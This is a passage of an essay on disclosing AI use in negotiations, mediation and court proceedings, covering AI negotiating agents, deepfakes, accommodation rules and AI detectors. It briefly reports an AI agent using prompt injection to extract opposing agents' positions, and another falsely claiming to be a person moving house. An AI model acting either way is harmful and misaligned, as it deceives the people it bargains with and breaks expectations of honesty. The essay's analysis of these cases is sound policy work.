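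If the other side asks whether a person is writing the messages and a party using an AI falsely says yes, the custom that excuses bluffing in negotiations doesn't excuse the lie, because nobody expects a bluff about that. People offer less and buy less when they think they are dealing with an AI. A party that hides the AI for that reason can't easily argue that the lie is immaterial because, for example, a used car is worth the same whoever haggles over it.

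Parties can refuse to answer questions about their use of AI, just as they can refuse to say what their lawyers advised. A party asked about using a chatbot can honestly reply, "I don't discuss how I prepare." Refusing works less well for an AI agent asked whether it is human, since most people would take the refusal as a no.

### Hidden advisers and hidden counterparts

A person who secretly takes advice from an AI during a negotiation still reads each offer and decides what to do. If the AI secretly negotiates in that person's place, the other side wrongly believes it is talking to a person. People already make this distinction with human help. An accountant negotiating with an employer can have her sister coach her at length, but if the sister phoned the employer and pretended to be her, the employer would have a fair complaint even if the accountant had approved every figure.

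In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games with help from an AI that could recommend moves, comment on the player's own ideas or negotiate alone. According to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), the participants preferred the AI that recommended moves, which kept them in control, but did better when the AI negotiated for them. If that advantage persists, more people will probably let an AI negotiate for them.

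When an AI agent negotiates for someone, the other side needs to know what it has authority to agree to, which is rarely a question when people bargain for themselves. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract that no human has reviewed. The Act also lets people cancel some mistakes they make when dealing with an automated system that gave them no chance to correct them. Someone who types an extra zero won't know to claim that right if they think a human received it.

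Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, writes, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic has considered having users sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The other side could see the part about the agent's authority without seeing the user's price limit.

Anthropic's trials show why a seller might worry about an AI agent's authority to make a deal, since owners whose agents often misjudge their preferences may well want to back out. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bargained over real belongings for 69 named employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents never asked their owners to approve a deal, which the company says is not how people should use them in the real world. One bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. In *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books after a five-minute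 chat with each owner. Their rankings of the books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

People also rely on promises that aren't in the contract. A landlord who tells a tenant he'll fix the boiler before winter will probably feel some obligation to do it, even if the lease doesn't mention the boiler. If an AI agent made the promise and the landlord never read it, nobody feels obliged.

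Appeals to sympathy raise a similar problem. One Project Deal participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it pleaded for a bike that would "turn everything around". His colleagues knew this was a joke. But another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, said it had replied slowly because it was busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human rather than acting as an AI agent. A stranger might excuse the delay because of the move, or lower a price after hearing a sadder story. People tell such lies too, but an agent's owner may not know that it has told one. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) notes that researchers still need to find out whether people respond to warmth from an AI as they do to warmth from a person.

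An AI can also keep negotiating without tiring. When a person spends three hours arguing over $50, they show that the money matters to them, because they gave up those hours. Software's persistence shows almost nothing about how much the money matters, but a tired opponent may mistake it for resolve and give in. Companies can do this to thousands of people at once. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation extends bargaining to suppliers a firm could never afford to deal with one by one, which multiplies errors as well as gains.

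### The call to Senator Cardin

A duty to disclose would not stop a deliberate impersonator. In September 2024, Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with a deepfake he took to be Dmytro Kuleba. Kuleba had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (2024).

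Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the caller's face and voice matched Kuleba's, but Cardin grew suspicious when the caller asked out-of-character questions about the coming American election. The caller also asked whether Cardin supported supplying long-range missiles for the war. Cardin ended the call and alerted the authorities. The real Kuleba said he was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters were behind it.

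Cardin said the deception was clear immediately, though his aides' account suggests it became clear only after some questions. Many American officials know Kuleba and his mannerisms, which gave Cardin an advantage. A deputy minister whom nobody in Washington had met would have been easier to impersonate.

An unguarded answer about missiles would have been valuable to the caller even without an agreement, so officials have to check who is calling before they start talking. After the call, the committee's staff was told to look closely at the phone numbers and email addresses of people claiming to be powerful.

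### What an honest AI negotiator loses

The case against disclosing an AI negotiator is that the party who discloses it gets a worse deal. Two experiments from 2019 gave early evidence of this.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. Some participants played with a person and others with a bot, and the researchers misled about half of them about their partner's identity. Participants cooperated more with bots they believed were human than with real humans. Telling people the truth about the bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. The researchers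 told another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot as human, but this made little difference to their behaviour.

People who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so the deception may have benefited the people deceived. The researchers suggest that the public might agree in advance to let machines go undisclosed, much as musicians audition behind a screen. The comparison is imperfect because the jury at a blind audition knows about the screen. And in a dispute over price, each dollar that an undisclosed bot saves its owner comes from the other side. Mittelstadt, an ethicist who commented on the study for Nature Middle East (2019), preferred that people have a right to know they are dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

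The loss was much larger in a field experiment on sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to calls from chatbots or human workers. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who were told were curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Some may have disliked automated sales calls, which is a reasonable preference for a company to respect. Disclosing later reduced the loss, but a company that waits until its pitch has worked keeps the sale partly by withholding the disclosure.

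Both experiments predate modern chatbots, and even then customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly. But the penalty hasn't disappeared. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal without the third. Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and nobody saw their own label.

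In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled Human. They were included in the final deal less often (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%), but about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms when they were included. When players labelled Human faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers gave 3.3 points to the opponent labelled Human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

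Some groups read that the AI was acting for a human, so a stingy offer would hurt a person. The penalty was £0.148 in those groups and £0.160 in groups where the AI supposedly acted for itself. The researchers couldn't rule out that the explanation helped slightly, but it clearly didn't remove the penalty.

Disclosure also gives the other side a chance to refuse to negotiate. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) asks whether businesses will deal fairly with buyers who send software to negotiate for them. Kern notes that a car dealer can control which prices it reveals and through which channels. A dealer might reasonably refuse to answer a thousand automated enquiries from people who aren't serious, but it has a weaker case for refusing one real buyer's AI agent while using a chatbot to answer its own customers.

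### When both sides send an AI

Knowing that the other negotiator is an AI can also show someone how to attack it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Friendly agents reached more deals but claimed less value in each, while dominant agents claimed more.

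The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection: it put commands in its messages to make opposing agents reveal their positions. This wouldn't work on a human, so a party who discloses an AI agent may invite the attack. But hiding the agent offers little protection, because an attacker can send the same message to everyone. Developers need to make agents resist it. A lawyer who used prompt injection would also struggle to explain how it differed from tricking the other side's paralegal into handing over a file.

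A notice that AI agents are bargaining adds nothing if both sides already know. All participants in Anthropic's Project Deal knew that agents were bargaining for them, but in some versions of the market Anthropic secretly varied which model represented them. For the same item, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less than the smaller Haiku 4.5, when the median price was $12. A broken bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them.

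Project Swap had a similar result. According to Colliander, upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its results about six times as much as telling it to be ruthless. But people don't have to tell an opponent how good their lawyer is, and they shouldn't have to name their model either. The person relying on the weaker agent is the one who needs that information, and the company supplying the agent should provide it.

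### Mediation and disabled parties

The penalty for disclosing AI use is hardest to justify when someone can't negotiate without AI. A tenant with aphasia might type "1400 no. 1250. stay" and have AI turn this into a polite letter to her landlord. If she chose the figure and approved the letter, she is in the same position as anyone with an adviser and needn't mention the AI.

If she can't keep up with a live exchange and sends an agent to bargain within limits she has set, the landlord should know that an agent is bargaining for her. She could write only, "Software is negotiating for me, and I will approve any agreement myself." Godazgar and colleagues' results suggest that this disclosure could cost her money. They didn't test a notice saying that the person makes the final decision, or one saying that software only words the person's own offers, and either notice might cost her less. American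 fair housing law may require a landlord who refuses all AI messages to make an exception for her.

With a mediator, the tenant might not have to tell the landlord about the software she uses to find words. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, forbid mediators to pass on what a party tells them in a private session without that party's consent, so she could explain the software in confidence. Under the standards, mediators should also explore accommodations when a party has difficulty taking part. The mediator could allow time for typed replies and avoid mistaking a long silence for a refusal. Before anyone signs, the mediator could check privately that she understands the terms and accepts them.

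Disclosing the use of AI only to the mediator works best in caucused mediation, where the mediator carries offers between the two sides and they may hardly speak to each other. It doesn't work if, for example, a landlord is exchanging messages directly with an AI agent he takes for the tenant, because he stays mistaken. If the landlord asks about AI, the mediator can decline to answer but can't lie. McGuireWoods notes that lawyers who mediate are subject to the profession's general ban on deception, though not to Rule 4.1.

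Lawyers may bluff a private mediator about their client's limits, just as they may bluff an opponent. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* explains that the ABA applies its stricter rule on honesty toward tribunals when the mediator is a judge. Neither rule allows a lawyer to claim falsely that the client wrote every message unaided.

The neutral party can also be an AI. *LLM Information Fiduciaries* describes a confidential language model that sits between two parties and proposes a new deal to replace theirs, and the new deal takes effect only if both accept it. The parties have to know about the model because the arrangement depends on their confiding in it.

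### Laws that reach private bargaining

Existing disclosure laws mostly protect consumers from businesses. California's bot law and Utah's AI law can both cover a company's AI agent that bargains with a consumer. A broader 2025 Maine law forbids businesses to use a chatbot in trade in a way that would mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they disclose that it is not. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under American robocall law, so many sales calls that use them need the recipient's consent in advance.

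The European Union's disclosure rule for AI systems that interact with people binds the company that provides the system. It can therefore apply even when a private person uses an AI agent to sell a sofa, but not when a chatbot only advises the seller.

Usually, none of these laws applies when two American lawyers settle a claim by email. If one of the supposed lawyers is an AI agent, the other has to rely on Rule 4.1, fraud law and asking whether they are dealing with an AI.

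## Who must be told, when, and how the duty can be enforced

When a lawyer settles a claim by email, asking is usually the only way to find out whether the other side is an AI. A court has more options because its staff can take requests in private, and its judges can demand answers and decide who hears them.

A court can limit disclosure of a speaker's AI use to the judge, or extend it to the opponent, the jury or everyone in the room. It can require disclosure before the hearing or only when somebody asks. It can also choose what must be disclosed: that the person uses AI, what the AI does, or the disability that makes it necessary. People easily confuse these choices. For example, a tenant who says in open court that she uses AI because she has aphasia has told strangers her diagnosis without telling the judge whether the software reads her sentences aloud or writes them for her.

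### Private requests in California and Massachusetts

Trinity Superior Court's *Rule 1.100. Requests for accommodations by persons with disabilities* (2020) sets out how a lawyer, party, witness or juror asks any California state court for an accommodation. They can apply in writing or orally, without the other side present, but must do so at least five court days ahead unless the court waives the deadline. They must describe the accommodation they need and the medical condition behind it. The court must keep the request, the medical details and the applicant's identity from anyone not "involved in the accommodation process".

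Judges normally avoid hearing from one side alone, because the other side can't reply. California reduces this danger by forbidding any mention of the merits of the case. A witness may tell the court's access coordinator that she has had a stroke and types her answers, but not that the defendant ran a red light.

Opponents have a right to be heard when an accommodation disadvantages them. In *Vesco v. Superior Court*, Gilbert (2013), writing for a California appeal court, considered a man's attempt to recover a house from his former partner, who was living there rent-free while he paid the mortgage. The trial judge twice postponed the trial because of her health, without letting him see her medical documents. Gilbert held that he was obviously involved in the accommodation process because the court was delaying his trial. He was entitled to notice, to see the documents and to argue against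 the delay. The trial judge could still protect her privacy by hearing the matter in private, sealing the record and ordering him not to reveal what he had read.

Merced Superior Court's *Disability Accommodations in California Courts* simplifies this for the public, saying that a request stays private unless it asks for a postponement. That rule may be too simple for AI. A lawyer who has to cross-examine a witness through software that rewords the answers also bears some of the burden, so Gilbert's reasoning arguably entitles the lawyer to know about the rewording. The same reasoning gives less support for handing over medical records, because the diagnosis doesn't show what the software did to an answer.

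According to the Massachusetts Court System's *How to ask the court for a reasonable accommodation*, a confidential form is enough to request a sign language interpreter, listening device or live captioning. A request that affects the other party's rights or the running of the courtroom needs a motion to the judge. Examples include requests to change how someone testifies or to bring one's own equipment. The motion goes into the case file, where the public may be able to read it unless the court agrees to keep it confidential.

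A litigant's own voice app would therefore need a motion, while captions supplied by the court would need only the form, even if both use AI. This makes some sense because a judge can't know what else is running on a private phone, but it exposes the people whose speech is most unusual. Only a party can file the motion, so a witness who speaks through a device has to explain this to one of the parties and hope that party files it.

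It would be fairer to divide the information between the motion and the confidential form, instead of dividing the requests. The motion could describe what the software does, so that the opponent can object, and the form could explain why the person needs it.

### Ground rules hearings

English criminal courts already come close to this. In a ground rules hearing, the judge and the advocates settle how a vulnerable witness will communicate before the witness gives evidence. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Criminal Practice Directions 2023* required judges to hold one in every trial with an intermediary and to consider one for any vulnerable witness or defendant. The Advocate's Gateway, which publishes guidance on questioning vulnerable people, quotes earlier directions that called discussing ground rules good practice whenever a witness had communication needs, even without an intermediary.

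The intermediary usually begins the process by assessing the witness and writing a report recommending changes. The judge, advocates and intermediary then discuss the arrangements and record them in a note, which the judge uses to enforce them. The judge must also explain any limits on questioning to the jury. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, lists the use of communication aids among the matters the judge can decide.

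For a witness who speaks through a voice clone, the note might record that the software reads out only what the witness types, that word prediction is off, and that the advocates will wait for the witness to finish typing. The advocates would learn this in time to object.

The main weakness is the resources it requires. The directions acknowledge that courts sometimes can't find a suitable intermediary for a defendant, and a twenty-minute hearing about an unpaid bill doesn't justify a separate hearing about software. For a case like that, a question on the hearing form about what the software does would have to be enough.

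*Fake Law, Real Trouble*, by Libbra and Shoaff, reports that an Illinois county judge's guidance allows AI in depositions and court proceedings only if, among other conditions, all parties consent to the specific tool. This ensures early and detailed disclosure, but it also gives each party a veto. A veto does little harm when the tool takes notes, but if the rule were applied to a speech device, one side could silence the other's witness by refusing consent. An opponent should be able to object to someone's voice software, but the judge should decide whether to allow it.

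### Device checks and direct questions

All these procedures depend on people coming forward. The High Court in London discovered Laimonas Jakstys's smart glasses largely because his equipment made noise. Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026) says his long pauses also made the opposing barrister suspicious, but pauses prove little when a witness speaks through an interpreter.

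His answers also changed when the glasses came off. Bainbridge, in *Witness evidence, technology and the court*, quotes the judge's finding that he then hesitated more and was "effectively seeking to stick to a script". The comparison was informative because he had no claim to need the glasses to speak. A person with aphasia would also do worse without their device, so a court shouldn't test them the same way.

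Checking devices before testimony is more reliable, but it has limits. heise online's *Smart glasses in the courtroom* explains that German law does not expressly require witnesses to disclose smart glasses. Courts there rely on security checks, house rules and the presiding judge's orders. Smart glasses often look ordinary, and some have prescription lenses that the wearer would struggle to see without. Hearing aids are also difficult to police, because many can play sound from a phone. A court that wants to stop witnesses from being fed answers this way should take away the phone and leave the hearing aid. Courts can't search the home of a witness who testifies by video, which is a good reason to hear disputed testimony in person where possible.

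A direct question takes almost no effort to ask and can cover every kind of help, but its wording matters. Someone reading captions would have to answer yes to "Are you using AI?", while someone whose cousin is whispering answers could truthfully say no. A better question is "Is any person or software suggesting what you should say?" Tom Applewhite, the lawyer in the Illinois hearing, would also have found it harder to satisfy that question by saying that he was writing notes into a system.

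Some people will refuse to say whether they are using an AI. Exterro's *Can ChatGPT Co-Counsel Your Deposition?* reports that when Delta's lawyer asked the plaintiff in *Jones v. Delta Air Lines* whether she was feeding information to ChatGPT during her deposition, she claimed attorney-client privilege. The judge rejected the claim because she had no attorney and wasn't one herself.

A court could ask every witness, straight after the oath, whether they are using AI to help them answer. Asking everyone would avoid singling out people with an unusual voice or a slow delivery. A determined cheat would lie, but a false answer under oath is a clear wrong in itself, and the court could punish it without working out how the AI had changed the testimony. An honest witness who hadn't realised that chatbots were forbidden would have a chance to put theirs away.

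### Detection software

Courts may hope that software can catch the people who lie. Suppose that 1,000 people speak at hearings and 50 of them hide their use of AI. A detector catches 90% of those who hide it and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

- **True accusations:** 50 × 0.90 = 45
- **False accusations:** 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, or about 48

The detector gives the right result for about 95% of speakers, yet slightly more than half of the people it flags are innocent. It also misses five people who hid their AI use. If only 10 of the 1,000 speakers were hiding AI use, it would correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag about 50 others.

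A flag is more useful when the court already has a reason for suspicion. If other evidence suggests a 50% chance that a speaker is hiding the use of AI, a flag from the same detector raises the probability to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. This calculation holds only if the detector responds to something other than what raised the suspicion. A judge who suspects a litigant because the answers sound polished would be counting the same evidence twice by relying on a detector that also reacts to polish.

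Unaided listeners would do much worse than this imaginary detector. At the error rates Barrington and colleagues found for cloned voices, listeners would catch about 31 of 50 hidden clones and wrongly accuse about 314 of the other 950 speakers.

Real detectors vary widely in accuracy. OpenAI withdrew its own text detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested newer products in 2025 and found that the best, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind on their material. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged only 1% of honest speakers, false accusations would fall from about 48 to about 10. But those tests used written passages. A spoken answer may be only one sentence long, and a witness reading from a screen can change the wording.

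In 2025, Chandra and colleagues tested detectors for synthetic audio and video on fakes that had circulated online the year before. The best commercial detectors classified about 89% of the audio and 78% of the video correctly. Freely available detectors did far worse than they had on older test sets.

Even a perfect voice detector would not show whether a person or an AI chose the words, which is what matters in many hearings. It would correctly flag the synthetic voice of a witness with motor neurone disease, even if the words were the witness's own, but would miss a lawyer reading out a chatbot's answers.

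AI text detectors also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%, so an honest writer could have lowered the risk of being flagged by using AI.

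Detectors don't have to be biased against non-native speakers. Jiang and colleagues, at the testing company ETS, built detectors using a large collection of graduate admission essays and reported in 2024 that the detectors were highly accurate and showed no such bias. A court would still need to know how its own detector performs on people like the litigant, which a vendor's average doesn't show.

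There is less evidence about disabled people. Bloomberg reported in 2024 on Moira Olmsted, an autistic student who received a zero after a detector flagged her work. She said her autism made her writing formulaic, and her teacher later changed the grade. One student's experience doesn't establish an error rate, and good figures for people who stutter or have slurred speech are hard to find. Until courts have such figures, judges should treat a flag as a reason to question the person and let them explain, not as proof.

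### What courts did when they found out

The way a speaker responds to that question may affect the outcome more than the AI did. Courts have reacted very differently to the cases already described:

| Case | How open the speaker was | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Horcasitas*: video of a dead man | Labelled the video as AI | Appeal judges threw out the sentence but punished nobody for the video |
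| *R v FGD*: rehearsal with a chatbot | Admitted it when asked | Trial judge halted the case; appeal judges ordered a retrial |
| *Dewald*: avatar arguing an appeal | Didn't mention it beforehand; admitted it when asked | Rebuke; he argued in person instead |
| *Huffman*: lawyer reading AI answers | Vague at first; admitted it when asked, then carried on | Rebuke and a new courtroom rule, but no sanction |
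| *Jones*: chatbot in a deposition | Admitted it was open; wouldn't say how she was using it | Ban on AI help; later dismissal for withholding evidence |
| *Oneta*: coaching through smart glasses | Hid it and denied it | All his evidence rejected; costs order |
| *Mendones*: fake witness videos | Presented them as real; gave an explanation the judge disbelieved | Permanent dismissal |

Concealment seems to explain much of the difference in outcomes. The two cases with the most serious deception ended worst for the people responsible, while Dewald and Applewhite, who admitted the truth when asked, received rebukes. Applewhite may also have benefited from the lack of a clear rule, since it is hard to punish someone for breaking an unwritten one. Wilkins quotes Judge Rosenstengel's remark that her new guideline states "what it previously thought went without saying".

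But the people who lied had also tampered with evidence, while Dewald and Applewhite were only presenting arguments. The table alone can't show whether the lying or the tampering mattered more. In the false-citation cases, which involve argument, lawyers who covered up their mistakes also generally fared worse than those who admitted them. Lying therefore appears to increase the punishment whatever the AI was used for.

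Courts decide whether the case can safely rely on what the AI produced, and then, separately, whether anyone deserves a penalty. Early disclosure should count heavily against a penalty, but it doesn't make the AI material safe to rely on, as *Horcasitas* shows.

Two of the outcomes had less to do with AI than they appear to. English courts usually order the losing side to pay most of the winner's costs, so Jakstys would probably have faced a large bill even without the glasses. The dismissal in *Jones* had other grounds, although a lawyer quoted by Exterro says the ChatGPT episode added to the history of disputes. The sample is also small, with seven cases from two countries, and it leaves out everyone who hid their use of AI successfully.

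### Five cases under the four positions

Penalties matter less if people know beforehand what they may do. The four positions give different answers to that, but they disagree less about particular people than their slogans suggest:

| Speaker | Always disclose | Prohibit some uses | Hold the speaker responsible | Communication aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness with motor neurone disease whose voice clone reads out typed words | Allow if announced | Allow | Allow | Allow and keep the diagnosis private |
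| Anxious litigant whose avatar recites the litigant's own argument | Allow if labelled beforehand | Could go either way | Allow if the litigant answers for it | Allow if simpler help won't do |
| Lawyer reading out a chatbot's answers | Allow if the judge knows | Ban | Allow, but punish bad arguments | Allow only what a disability requires |
| Witness using AI translation | Allow if announced | Allow if it adds nothing | Doubtful, as the witness can't check it | Allow if it is accurate enough |
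| Litigant whose tool rewords each answer | Allow if announced | Ban for testimony | Allow for argument | Allow with safeguards |

The voice clone is the easiest case because under all four positions the witness may speak with it, and they differ only over the announcement. Telling the jury "The witness types the answers and this device reads them aloud" should satisfy supporters of disclosure without revealing a diagnosis. Some people would still prefer no announcement, but in a trial the jury's need to know that the tone is synthetic outweighs that preference.

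The AI translation is the hardest case for the responsibility position, because a witness who knows no English can swear to tell the truth but can't vouch for the English version. The witness can't use accommodation law either, since speaking Lithuanian isn't a disability, and has to rely on the right to a fair hearing. But supporters of every position could accept a tested system that keeps a record of the original words, with a human interpreter to check any disputed passage. If the court can't provide those safeguards, it should use a human interpreter from the start.

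People disagree about whether a court should let a litigant present an argument through an avatar, but they agree that the litigant must disclose it. Even someone who thinks speakers should be free to choose their own tools needs to know whose argument the avatar is presenting, because otherwise nobody can be held responsible for it. A court could reasonably refuse the avatar if simpler help would do, especially since the avatar only spares the litigant from delivering the prepared part of the hearing.

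People disagree most sharply about lawyers who use a chatbot in court. One side would ban the chatbot, and the other would allow it and punish bad arguments when they occur. Both expect the lawyer to consider an answer before giving it and to tell the truth if the judge asks where it came from. A judge who has doubts can ask the lawyer to put the phone down and explain the last point again. A lawyer who understood the point will be able to explain it, in speech or by typing, but one who was only reciting probably won't. This check makes a complete ban less necessary.

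The rewording tool is the hardest case, because people who represent themselves both testify and argue their own case. "I paid the rent in March, so the notice is invalid" begins as testimony and ends as legal argument. If the tenant typed "think paid march", the tool has removed a doubt that the landlord's lawyer was entitled to ask about. The judge could first take the facts under oath, with the tenant approving each sentence, and then let the tool reword the legal argument freely.
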